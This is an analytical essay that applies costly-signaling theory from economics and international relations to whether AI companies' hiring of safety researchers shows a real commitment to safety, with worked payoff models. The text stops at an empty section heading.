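# Costly Signals of Safety Commitment by AI Companies

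## What a costly signal is and why AI companies' safety claims need one

A costly signal is an action that reveals something about whoever takes it, because a different kind of actor would not find it worthwhile. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how job applicants convince employers of abilities that an interview does not show. Scholars of international relations later used it to explain why governments believe some threats and promises and ignore others. In the 2020s, researchers began to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Outsiders can rarely check these companies' claims that they take safety seriously.

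The question matters most for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ safety staff, whose main work is to find, measure or reduce the risks of AI systems. Safety staff test new models for dangerous abilities, try to make them misbehave before the public does, develop training methods that keep them behaving as intended, and study their inner workings for signs of trouble. Some of this work improves products, but some has no obvious commercial use. The company knows how many people do the work, how much computing power they get and whether managers act on what they find. Everyone else sees mostly blog posts, papers, job advertisements and interviews, a gap in knowledge that economists call an information asymmetry.

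### What outsiders would do if they believed the company

Several audiences have a stake in whether a company's safety claims are credible. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) lists workers, competitors, consumers and regulators, who may each interpret the same conduct differently. A researcher might take a lower-paid job at a company if she believed it would act on her results. If they believed the company's safety claims, a hospital might pay more for its model or trust it with more tasks, a government might send its few inspectors elsewhere, and a rival might keep up safety work it would otherwise have dropped to save time.

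Customers cannot easily judge whether an AI system is safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares complex AI models to aviation software, whose safety the people who depend on it cannot evaluate. Customers who cannot tell a risky system from a safe one cannot pay less for the risky one, so the company has a reason to spend too little on safety. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if a failure might be irreversible. Regulators who cannot tell which systems are safe may write rules that are too strict or too lax. Even if customers could tell, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product and so have no purchase to withhold.

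Outsiders also have a reason for suspicion, which is that caution is expensive. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all three then at OpenAI, count the price of data curation, testing and research, the revenue from systems that a careful company declines to build, and the possible loss of first place in the market. They doubt that later sales or avoided lawsuits will always make up for it. (Their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they concede that this may not exist.)

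A company may not know how safe its own systems are. Askell and colleagues point out that even people who understand the technical details find the risks of a neural network hard to measure. A sincere company can therefore release a dangerous model. Outsiders could learn from good evidence of commitment how hard a company is trying, which is worth knowing, but not whether its efforts have worked.

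### Cheap talk

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false, and so proves little. A careless company can say it puts safety first as easily as a careful one can. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example. They say such talk can still provide some evidence, though it is noisy, because officials who stress the same aims for years reveal something about their priorities.

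A statement of commitment can be false without being a lie. Rosenstock observes that the people who write a company's ethical principles may report their intentions honestly, yet the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do. Whether the company follows the principles depends on its internal constraints and its market, both of which may be outside the writers' control.

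An outsider who discounts cheap talk needs to see an action that a less committed company would not copy. An expensive action does not necessarily meet this test.

### A job market with two kinds of worker

The standard model of costly signaling comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Suppose half of the applicants are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2. Applicants can acquire education, which in this example does not make them more productive. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, counting effort and boredom as well as money.

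Suppose now that the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who meets the threshold spends 1.5 on education and keeps 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without any education, so less productive workers don't get the education. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so getting the education is worthwhile. After hiring, the employer finds that the educated workers are worth 2, as it guessed, and has no reason to change the pay scale. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect. This outcome is called separating because only one kind of sender sends the signal, which makes the signal informative.

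If education cost both kinds of worker the same amount, 1 per unit, it would no longer separate them. Nobody would clear a bar of 1.5, and everybody would clear one that was low enough. No bar would divide the two groups, because workers facing the same costs and rewards make the same choice. Making education equally more expensive for everyone would not help. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for those who have the quality in question, so expense alone does not show that someone has it.

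When both kinds act alike, the result is a pooling outcome, and the signal carries no information. Suppose an employer requires 0.4 units of education and pays everyone who has them 1.5, the average worth of the whole pool. If education costs all workers the same, each keeps 1.1. The employer would be suspicious of anyone without the education and pay them only 1, so everyone gets it. Spence concludes that a job can have stable entry requirements that serve no function. Pooling can also occur when costs differ between the groups, so a cost difference makes separation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

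Several details of the model are relevant to AI companies. A committed company corresponds to the productive worker, and a safety team, for example, corresponds to the diploma.

Education in the example is pure waste, but Spence notes that it can also be productive. If it is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. Safety work that also sells the product has the same problem, because a company with no interest in safety would pay for it too.

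Signaling also depends on which amounts of education are available. If applicants could buy only one unit or three, productive workers could not set themselves apart, because less productive workers could easily match one unit, and three would cost more than the higher wage is worth.

Signaling can also leave everyone poorer. In the example with the bar at 1.5, the less productive workers end up with 1 and the more productive with 1.25, whereas without any education the employer would have paid all of them the average of 1.5. David Autor, in lecture notes on the model for MIT students, stresses that people may have a private incentive to produce information that costs more than it is worth to society. The productive workers gain from signaling if they are rare enough. If they were only one in five, the average wage would be 1.2, less than the 1.25 they get by signaling. By the same arithmetic,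 a committed company gains most from a signal when its audience thinks poorly of the whole industry.

Employers in Spence's job market model hire repeatedly, see how people perform and correct their mistaken beliefs. People judging frontier AI companies have no good equivalent of this feedback. There are few such companies, and a choice between safety and a very large gain, which would reveal a company's real priorities, may come rarely or be made in private. Wrong beliefs about a company could therefore last for years. However, Spence modeled people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. A large company that recruits every year and deals with the same regulators can have such a reputation and lose it.

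### Four ways to pay

Signals can be costly in different ways, and these differ in what they prove. The four types used here come from the study of threats between states. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon adapted two mechanisms from Spence's work and named them sinking costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's pair rests on two distinctions, whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the sender goes on to do. These distinctions give four combinations, and Quek named the missing two installment costs and reducible costs. The 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four mechanisms to AI.

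A sunk cost is one that the sender pays at the start and cannot recover. CSET's examples include large investments in infrastructure for testing AI systems, such as testbeds. A company that has built a test facility has spent the money whether or not it ever acts on the results. The spending can therefore be evidence of what the company wanted at the time, but it doesn't hold the company to that later.

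Tying hands, by contrast, means making a public commitment that harms the sender only if the sender breaks it. CSET gives the example of a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. Such a commitment is cheap talk unless someone would notice a breach and penalize the company for it.

An installment cost falls due over time for as long as the commitment lasts. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, where building the base is a sunk cost and guarding and staffing it every year is an installment cost. The counterparts in CSET's report are sustained verification of AI systems and the use of tools that track how data centers use their AI chips. The weakness of an installment signal is that the sender may stop paying. Quek concludes that such a signal may need to be backed by tied hands, for example a public promise to keep paying.

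A sender pays reducible costs up front but can recover part of them by following through on what it said it would do. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but will suffer less if it carries out its threat to fight, so the shelters make the threat more believable. CSET's AI example is investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose workings people can follow. The company spends the money early, and if it does examine its models closely, it will presumably recover some of that money by finding faults sooner.

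Most real signals mix these kinds. Fearon found few pure cases of a sunk cost, and mobilizing troops, the usual example, also ties a government's hands. CSET's general definition describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender is penalized if it backs down or fails to make good. That fits tied hands well but sunk costs badly, since a sender bears a sunk cost just as much when it keeps its word. CSET applied the scheme to military AI, governments' promises to build democratic values into AI, and the way companies release large language models. One of its examples of company releases is Anthropic's delay in releasing its model Claude.

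In December 2017, Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults to test how much the cost of a threat affects whether people believe it. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat had cost X, or would cost it, 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

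| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of signal, a low cost did not raise credibility. Scores fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. One explanation is Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. For installment costs, even the difference between no cost and high cost was not statistically significant, which suggests that people discount future costs.

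The experiment supports less than the table might suggest. The threats without a cost were all essentially the same, yet their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone moved opinion by more than a point. Comparisons within a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows. The respondents were also judging a threat of war between two unnamed countries rather than a company's promise to be careful. The caution about small gestures probably still applies to companies. An audience that knows what a company could afford may consider a token expense no better than a statement, or slightly worse.

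### When the wrong kind of sender has more to gain

In Spence's job market, both kinds of worker gain 1 from passing as productive, and only their costs differ. Suppose instead that the less productive workers gained 3. They would then meet any education requirement below 3, while the productive workers would meet only those below 2. No requirement could single out the productive workers, even though education still costs them half as much.

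Patell and Guest argue that something like this happens when a state tries to prove that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. Both a restrained state and an aggressive one want to avoid a preventive attack while they build the lead, but the aggressive state wants this more because it also plans to exploit the lead. It will therefore match any sunk cost or installment cost, wait until it has the lead, and then exploit it. Tying hands works little better in their analysis, since a state that strong may not care who disapproves. They consider reducible costs somewhat more promising, such as assets in escrow that the state forfeits if it breaks its word, provided that the deposit is worth more than what the state would gain by breaking it.

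The argument still applies to AI companies, but with less force than to superpowers, because a company stands to gain less and remains subject to courts and governments. If the first company to build a far more capable system expects enormous profits, then being trusted for the few years it takes to get there is most valuable to a company that intends to drop its caution at the end. Safety spending that looks very large against this year's budget may be small compared with those profits.

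Patell and Guest add that a sender's character can change, although signaling models usually assume it stays fixed. Governments get new leaders, and leaders adopt new aims. The same happens at companies, so a signal sent by a sincere management gives outsiders little information about the management that may replace it.

### Honest senders usually pay as well

A careful company could tie its hands by making a large public commitment and keeping it, but Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why this works better for threats than for assurances. A government that sincerely threatens war can stake its whole reputation on the threat at no cost, since it will never back down. A government that wants to convince others of its peaceful aims generally has to give something up. It may cut its forces or pass over territory it could easily take, which leaves it weaker against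 third parties that made no such sacrifice. A signal is credible because of what it would cost a dishonest sender. The cost to an honest sender doesn't make it more credible, but signals of reassurance that are costly for dishonest senders tend to be costly for honest ones too.

Signals are hard to interpret because honest senders avoid strong ones and send weak ones, which dishonest senders can copy. A safety-minded AI company is in much the same position, because the people and computing power it moves to safety research can't help it compete with companies that moved nothing. If a company stays silent or sends only a weak signal, that is therefore poor evidence of bad faith.

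Some signals of peaceful intent require little sacrifice, but they also prove little. Where defensive weapons are more efficient than offensive ones, a peaceful state loses nothing by buying only defensive weapons. Yoder points out that many hostile states would do the same, so only the most aggressive would stand out. Education that is too productive is a weak signal in Spence's model for the same reason.

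Yoder raises another difficulty that also applies to AI companies. Observers often cannot tell why a state is cooperating, and states with hostile aims have good reason to encourage the favorable interpretation. Similarly, a company could do research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably because it cares about safety or because customers complain when the model ignores them, and the published paper might look the same in either case. Yoder adds that a rising power has a particular incentive to behave well while it is still weak, because opposition at that stage could stop its rise. A young company that needs recruits and the goodwill of regulators is under similar pressure.

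### Why rivals' beliefs matter

Recruits and customers can each act on their own beliefs, but what a competitor should do depends on what it expects the others to do. Askell and colleagues describe the danger as a race to the bottom. One company trims its safety work to move faster. This worsens its rivals' prospects in the race, so they trim their own safety work to catch up. The companies may end up in roughly the same positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

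They set out the condition for avoiding this with two companies that each choose between developing responsibly ("cooperating") and not doing so ("defecting"). Cooperation in this sense does not mean that the companies stop competing, only that both keep up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Let p be the probability, in one company's eyes, that the other will cooperate. Write a for its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects while the other cooperates, and d if both defect. It should cooperate when

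p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With invented payoffs of a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, both companies do best if both are careful, but being careful alone is the worst outcome. The condition becomes 4p > p + 2, so the company should be careful if it thinks the chance that the other will be too is above two thirds. At 50 percent, caution is worth 2 and cutting corners 2.5, so the company cuts corners. At 80 percent, caution is worth 3.2 and cutting corners 2.8. A believable signal from the rival that raised the company's estimate from 50 to 80 percent would therefore make caution the better business decision, even with no change in the technology or the market.

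If c rises from 3 to 5, cutting corners against a careful rival becomes the best result of all. The condition becomes 4p > 3p + 2, which no probability can satisfy. Each company defects even if it is certain of the other's good intentions, although both would still prefer mutual care to mutual carelessness. Signals alone will not help in such a market, and the payoffs have to change. Askell and colleagues suggest that liability, regulation and customers who pay less for unsafe products could change them. Whether signals alone can help therefore depends on which set of numbers is closer to the real contest between AI companies, and the model cannot show which one is.

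The model has only one round, which makes the problem look harder than it is, because companies that interact repeatedly can reward care and punish carelessness. Over time, both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves. But the model also makes the problem look easier by assuming that each company can see whether the other has cooperated. In practice, safety investment comes in degrees, and a company may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Without that knowledge, it has little besides the signals on which to base p.

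### Whether ordinary conduct tells more than a commitment

Rosenstock thinks this account is too narrow because it covers only signals that a company sends on purpose. Rosenstock uses "beneficence signaling" to mean all the ways developers can show that their technology and methods are good for society, which could include any visible act or omission. On this view, concentrating on formal commitments causes problems because every company would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it. Outsiders then spend their effort on making the promise hard to evade, in a field where even experts struggle to judge whether a company has complied. Outsiders may also lack the power to extract a promise, but they can always watch what the company does in the ordinary course of business.

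The best signals in this account are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle cannot do the same. Bright coloring on a poisonous frog is weaker evidence, because harmless frogs can have it too. Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two views of the same thing, since either can keep senders who lack a quality from signaling that they have it. The objection is therefore compatible with the theory of costly signals, but it widens the search beyond pledges to hiring, spending, release dates and anything else a company cannot easily stage.

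The objection is partly right. Conduct that a company does not think of as a message is less likely to be a performance, but only while nobody rewards it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, and the story of the colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. If recruits and officials started to rank companies by the number of safety papers, the companies would find ways to produce more of them. Academic publication could even worsen the problem by making a commercial message look like disinterested science. The sensible response is to watch several kinds of evidence rather than rely on any single count.

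The most revealing conduct also tends to be hidden from outsiders. Whether a safety team gets the extra month of testing it asks for would reveal more about a company than its published principles, but that is decided in private meetings. The conduct outsiders can see is often ambiguous. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so an observer can mistake a budget decision for a deliberate signal. A company could let outsiders see more, but CSET notes that such openness has to compete with privacy and security, and a company that wants to keep its safety disputes private can cite either one, sincerely or not.

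## The argument that hiring safety researchers shows commitment

A company that pays people to do research it cannot sell gives up money that a company with no concern for safety would keep. This is the intuition behind treating safety hiring as a costly signal. Spelled out, it rests on five premises:

1. The team costs the company something that matters to it.
2. Net of its benefits, the team would cost an uncommitted company more than a committed one.
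3. Outsiders can observe the team.
4. The company cannot easily reverse the decision.
5. No private benefit, such as easier recruitment, explains the hiring equally well.

Parts of the argument were in print by 2019. Askell and colleagues noted in one footnote that AI companies increasingly had teams dedicated to safe and ethical development, and in another that companies should pay more for credible demonstrations that they intend to cooperate. They did not present the teams as such a demonstration. They suggested that companies earn trust by, among other things, explaining release decisions, letting outsiders visit and opening systems to detailed scrutiny.

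The careers organization 80,000 Hours published an interview the same year, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, whose highlights discuss disclosing risks rather than hiring safety researchers. OpenAI had just announced its language model GPT-2 and said openly that it was holding the model back for fear of misuse. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared this to a lawn mower company leading its press campaign with the news that its mowers sometimes leak oil. Disclosing a risk in this way may be costly.

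### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to pay for a team that studies how AI systems might deceive their testers. Let k be the team's yearly cost, s the commercial benefit of its work, and v the value the company places on the safety it produces. Let R be the value of the extra recruits, customers and goodwill from officials that the company gains if outsiders believe it is committed to safety. The company hires the team if k − s − v is no more than R.

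Write vC for the value a committed company places on safety and vU for the value an uncommitted one does. Only the committed company hires when

k − s − vC ≤ R < k − s − vU.

With R = 150, k = 200, s = 0, vC = 100 and vU = 0, the team costs the committed company a net 100. The company gains 150 from being believed, so it comes out 50 ahead. The uncommitted company would pay 200 to gain 150, so it does not hire. The table shows what happens when the other numbers change, with vC and vU held fixed.

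| Case | R | k | s | Net cost if committed | Net cost if uncommitted | Who hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 150 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 200 | Committed only |
| Research also helps sales | 150 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 120 | Both |
| Very large reward | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 200 | Both |
| Small reward | 80 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 200 | Neither |
| Helps sales, but larger team | 150 | 250 | 80 | 70 | 170 | Committed only |

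If the research brings in 80 of commercial benefit, the uncommitted company can afford to copy the signal, so the argument requires research with no commercial use. Hiring a large enough team can still distinguish the two companies even if its research is commercially useful. But outsiders would need to know the commercial benefit, s, to calculate how large the team must be, and they can't see the company's private accounts. They don't need that calculation when s is clearly zero.

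If the reward is small, neither company hires, so the absence of a team does not prove indifference. The signal works only for rewards from 100 up to 200, a range as wide as the gap between vC and vU. Changing the team's size or usefulness moves this range up or down, but only a bigger difference in how much the companies care can widen it.

These numbers hold R fixed, as if outsiders never noticed that everyone was hiring. Suppose instead that outsiders start out believing half of all companies are committed, and reward each company in proportion to their confidence in it. A company earns 150 if they are certain it is committed, 75 if they think the chance is even, and nothing if it has no team. If every company hired, each would earn 75, which is less than the 120 the commercially useful team costs an uncommitted company. Some uncommitted companies would drop their teams, which would raise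 outsiders' confidence in the companies that kept theirs. This would continue until only a quarter of uncommitted companies had teams. A company with a team would then have an 80 percent chance of being committed and would earn exactly 120, so having a team would still be evidence of commitment, though weaker than if only committed companies hired. But if companies earn 1,000 when outsiders are certain, they earn 500 at even odds, far more than the team's cost of 200. Every uncommitted company then keeps its team, and outsiders learn nothing from seeing one.

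### What a safety team costs

Safety staff are arguably expensive because research talent is scarce. Fortune (2024) reported pay packages as high as $10 million for experienced AI researchers and engineers. Many safety researchers could also build products, so a company that assigns them to safety loses that work in addition to paying their salaries. Askell and colleagues note that securing scarce research talent early can give a company a lasting advantage. A company that puts such people on safety gives up part of that advantage.

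Hiring safety researchers is a weaker signal of commitment from a large company than from a small one, because the same payroll takes up a smaller share of its money. A team of 100 people who each cost $500,000 a year in salary, benefits and stock would cost $50 million. That is half the budget of a startup that spends $100 million a year. If OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year, it is 0.1 percent of revenue. Even if all 100 people earned $10 million, the team would cost OpenAI only 2 percent of its revenue. To spend half its revenue on safety staff at $500,000 each, OpenAI would have to employ 50,000 of them. These shares may understate the financial burden, because revenue is not profit and payroll leaves out the computing power that the researchers use.

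In the model, the signal's strength depends on the team's cost relative to the reward, so a team that takes up a small share of revenue can still be informative. But the reward tends to grow with the company. If a reputation for safety raised OpenAI's revenue by just 1 percent, that would add $500 million a year, ten times the assumed payroll. A company with no interest in safety would pay for the team on those terms. A team of fixed size therefore becomes weaker evidence of commitment as its employer grows.

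The size of the reward also depends on whether rivals respond. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, expects them to, because developers can more easily play it safe when they know that others are doing so. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, is much more doubtful. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that many AI developers do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks or do not mind taking them. He expects that Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it withdrew from the race. If he is right, a company's safety team will do little to persuade rivals to be more cautious, and most of the reward has to come from recruits, customers and officials.

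### Why the cost should differ

In Spence's model, productive workers find education easier. But a safety researcher's salary seems to be about the same for every company, so any difference between companies has to come mainly from v, the value they place on the work.

Askell and colleagues often assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, though they call the assumption implausible. People who care about the effects of AI run these companies, invest in them and work for them. A company may also fear that its models will cause a disaster and expect safety research to save it from one. So v, the value a company places on the research, depends partly on what it believes. An executive who thinks the danger is small will place little value on the research, and will look from outside much like one who knows the danger and doesn't care.

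The two companies' payrolls may differ if safety researchers demand extra pay to work for a company they distrust. If they want 30 percent more, the uncommitted company's cost rises from 200 to 260. Even after 80 of commercial benefit from the research, its net cost is 180, which exceeds the reward of 150, so only the committed company hires. This result depends on applicants judging employers better than the public does.

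The difference in cost may not be large enough, for two reasons. First, an uncommitted company may have more to gain from being trusted, as Patell and Guest argue about states. If its reward were 250 rather than 150, it would pay 200 for the team. Second, safety researchers are trying to reduce the cost of safety. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a company can get very large safety benefits for a very small "safety tax", the competitive disadvantage of being careful, and that rivals are more likely to copy measures that cost little. Lower costs would be good for safety, but they would make adopting the measures weaker evidence of commitment.

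### What outsiders see of a team

Safety researchers sign papers, speak at conferences and describe their jobs online, so a company would struggle to fake a large safety team. In this respect hiring is better evidence than a statement of principles. Outsiders can also see who joined, which matters because a researcher with other offers learns things about an employer that the public does not.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith describes his move from a funder to an AI company. He worries that joining will lead people to trust Anthropic too much, but concedes that "there is in fact some signal here", since Anthropic's attitudes toward safety made him more comfortable going there than to some of its competitors. He also says that he does not endorse everything the company has done, and that he knows safety researchers who are right to work at places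 he considers more likely to be harmful overall. A well-known researcher's decision to join is therefore some evidence about the employer, but the researcher may only have thought the job would be useful.

Outsiders find it harder to judge what a team does. Rosenstock observes that sellers can cheat more easily with a vague unit such as a bushel than with a kilogram, and that buyers tend to tolerate small departures from normal usage. The job title "safety researcher" is similarly vague. 80,000 Hours, which runs a job board of roles selected for their social value, removed an engineering job at an AI company after a complaint because the job looked more focused on capabilities than the original listing had. If people who screen such jobs professionally can misread one, a journalist counting job titles is unlikely to judge the work accurately.

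A team's authority is even harder to see. A commenter on *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a post about the group OpenAI set up to assess catastrophic risks, asked whether senior management would listen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. If not, the commenter wrote, the team could be an example of safetywashing, with the company's course already decided. This test is demanding, since a team could prevent a great deal of harm without being able to stop the research. But a team that can never change an expensive decision costs the company only the team's salaries.

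Visible precautions can even make an observer more worried. A commenter on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* imagines a school planning something almost certain to kill everyone involved, while an administrator promises that they will all wear hard hats. The promise shows that the school has considered the danger and settled on an inadequate answer, which may be harder to correct than ignorance. The commenter admits that the comparison overstates how obvious the danger from AI is, but it still shows a weakness in the argument from hiring, because a company can sincerely pay for a safety team that has no prospect of solving the problem.

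### How easily a company can reverse the decision

Dismissing a safety team harms the company. The people who leave are well informed and may become public critics, future applicants will hear about it, and the company may lose research that took years to set up. A company that has hired 100 specialists is in this sense more committed than one that has only published a pledge.

Hiring safety researchers may not cost a company enough to show commitment. Their salaries are an installment cost, which the company can stop paying, and OpenAI has disbanded more than one safety team. A company can also move researchers off safety work without firing them. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, points out that managers can tell employees to do research they never signed up for, and the employees can comply or lose their jobs.

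An uncommitted company can profit from hiring a safety team briefly, because outsiders are slow to notice changes. Suppose it pays 200 for a team in the first year and then quietly moves the members to product work. If outsiders take three years to notice, the company collects the yearly reward of 150 three times, or 450 in total. It comes out 250 ahead, whereas paying 200 every year to keep the team would have lost it money.

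AI may also make safety staff easier to replace. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that the threat to leave gives safety researchers leverage only while the company cannot replace them, and that they might stay scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. If AI systems take over much of the research, a company could dissolve its human team and still claim that the work continues, a claim outsiders would find harder to check than a staff list.

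### Secret teams, donated teams and a company with no product

Some unusual cases show which premises matter. Take a safety team that a company keeps secret. Nobody can reward the company for it, so R is zero, and the company hires only if it values the work at more than its net cost. The committed company in the example would not, because it values the work at 100 and the team costs 200. One that valued it at 250 would. A secret team is therefore better evidence of concern than a public one, but only for someone who finds out about it, and only if the company did not mean them to. (A company that wanted credit for modesty could arrange a leak.)

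A company can also have a good reason for secrecy. Ellen warns that research on dangerous capabilities inside an AI company can inspire others to build them. A careful company might therefore publish less, and so get less credit than a careless one that publishes everything.

If a donor pays for the team, the donor sends the costly signal instead of the company. If the donor covers 180 of the 200, any company would pay the remaining 20 for a reward of 150. The company may still bear other costs, such as computing power, access to unreleased models and the risk that the researchers publish something embarrassing. If these come to more than 150, hosting the team can again distinguish committed companies from uncommitted ones. Because the donation is not evidence of the company's commitment, an outsider should look at what access the researchers received.

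Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. The company's founding plan was to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people. Under this plan, the company gives up all the revenue it could earn in the meantime, which is a much larger sacrifice, relative to its size, than OpenAI would make with a 100-person team.

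Yet the plan fits two different motives. A founder might choose it out of fear that commercial pressure would erode safety, or out of a belief that customers were a distraction from reaching superintelligence first. Investors could support either founder, because the eventual payoff would be far larger than the lost revenue. Forgoing a product sets both founders apart from someone who wants money soon, but outsiders still can't tell from it which motive a founder has. They also can't count the safety staff separately when the company describes its whole purpose as building safe AI.

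The plan is also reversible, because the company can decide to release a product at any time and the people who chose the plan may leave. Zero G Talent's *AI safety engineers have become tech's most poached hire* reports that Safe Superintelligence lost its cofounder Daniel Gross to Meta. The article presents this as a rival buying a safety-focused startup's people rather than the startup giving in to commercial pressure. Either would create a similar practical problem for an outsider who had relied on the founders' intentions.

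### Changing a company from within

Another common defense of safety jobs at AI companies is that the staff make their employer behave better. This can be true even if the hiring proves nothing about the company's commitment, because researchers hired for show might gradually persuade its managers. A sincere company might also hire researchers who turn out to have no influence.

One defender, replying to Ellen's post, argued that the beliefs of an organization's members tend to converge over time, so a company in which some people argue persuasively that AI could kill everyone will take the danger more seriously than one in which nobody does. If the worried people stay away, the commenter added, someone less skilled and less concerned takes the job. The commenter also thought that an engineer who builds the models might have more influence than a member of the safety team, because colleagues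 expect safety staff to worry. 80,000 Hours, also replying to the post, defended working at these companies and said that even jobs outside safety could be the best career step for some of its readers.

Carlsmith adds that frontier AI companies are well placed to share credible evidence of danger, set an example in testing their models and support regulation. He thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. Karnofsky makes a similar case. He expects that if everyone who shared his fears avoided AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the remaining developers would be less careful. He has a large financial stake in the question, since his wife cofounded Anthropic and is its president.

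Critics argue that the company changes the staff instead. Ellen describes safety researchers who work long hours among highly paid colleagues and gradually lose perspective, while competition pushes their employers to focus on products. Ellen also rejects judging each job separately by who would otherwise take it. If respected organizations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would learn that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain, which no individual refusal could achieve.

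Carlsmith takes seriously the worries that company shares can discourage an employee from pushing for measures that would hurt the business, and that Anthropic already employs so much of the field's talent that a shared mistake there could be serious. He negotiated the freedom to write publicly without the company's approval, except about his work there, and says losing the ability to write what he wants would be a strong reason to leave.

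Much of this disagreement is about whether insiders would resist when it mattered. The commenter who defended safety jobs expected employees to risk their careers by speaking out once a system became dangerous. Ellen answered that by then the companies would have too much market and political power for anyone to restrain them, and she wanted employees to expose present harms. Both positions depend on guesses about how people will behave under pressure they have not yet faced.

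The signal also depends on how much influence safety staff have inside the company. If they push it toward caution, an uncommitted company has a reason besides payroll not to hire them. Suppose it expects their interference to cost it 50, so that vU is −50. Even when the research brings in 80, the team's net cost to that company is 170, more than the reward of 150, so only the committed company hires. An uncommitted company would do better to hire researchers who are unlikely to cause trouble, or to keep them away from important decisions. The critics' complaint that safety staff have too little power is therefore also a reason to doubt the signal.

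### Recruitment and reputation

Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. If so, a company with no interest in safety might still hire safety researchers.

Defenders of these companies largely agree that a commitment to safety helps them recruit. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 for much the same safety job at Anthropic, *Fortune* suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety might become increasingly important in the competition for talent. Critics see safety hiring as advertising, but Karnofsky wants responsible companies to have an advantage in recruiting, because competitors would then have to improve their own practices to attract the same people.

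A benefit of this kind does not necessarily defeat the signal, since productive workers in Spence's model also get educated because it pays. The signal fails if an uncommitted company would gain enough to do the same, and a large company might. To take an invented example, if a company had 1,000 researchers who each earned $1 million a year and would accept 5 percent less to work for a company they considered responsible, it would save $50 million a year. That would cover the entire cost of the 100-person safety team, even if the team's work brought in no revenue.

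How long the benefit lasts can also depend on its source. If capabilities researchers join because they believe the company is careful, the benefit is part of R and may disappear when they learn otherwise. If they just enjoy having interesting colleagues, the benefit is part of s, and an uncommitted company can keep it indefinitely.

A company may also need to tell investors a different story. *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, an opinion piece, lists arguments that its author thought OpenAI was making at the same time. One is that OpenAI cares a great deal about safety, which helps with the public and regulators. Another is that safety needs few resources and will not put OpenAI at a disadvantage, which reassures investors. Both could be true, but the second undermines the idea that safety spending is a sacrifice. CSET notes more generally that when an actor sends several signals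 at once, they may contradict each other.

The most cynical explanation, which *AI safety has 12 months left* considers, is that AI companies do safety research only because their star capabilities researchers want it. A company with that motive would pay salaries for research with no commercial use and might keep its safety team for years. But it would have no reason to care whether the team's findings were correct or to delay a model because of them.

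## Which safety research has no commercial use

The argument from hiring works best for research with no commercial use, meaning research that neither improves a current product nor helps to sell it within the company's planning period. Much of what safety staff do has always had commercial use, and some work that once had none has since become commercially useful.

### Eighty papers from 2022 to 2024

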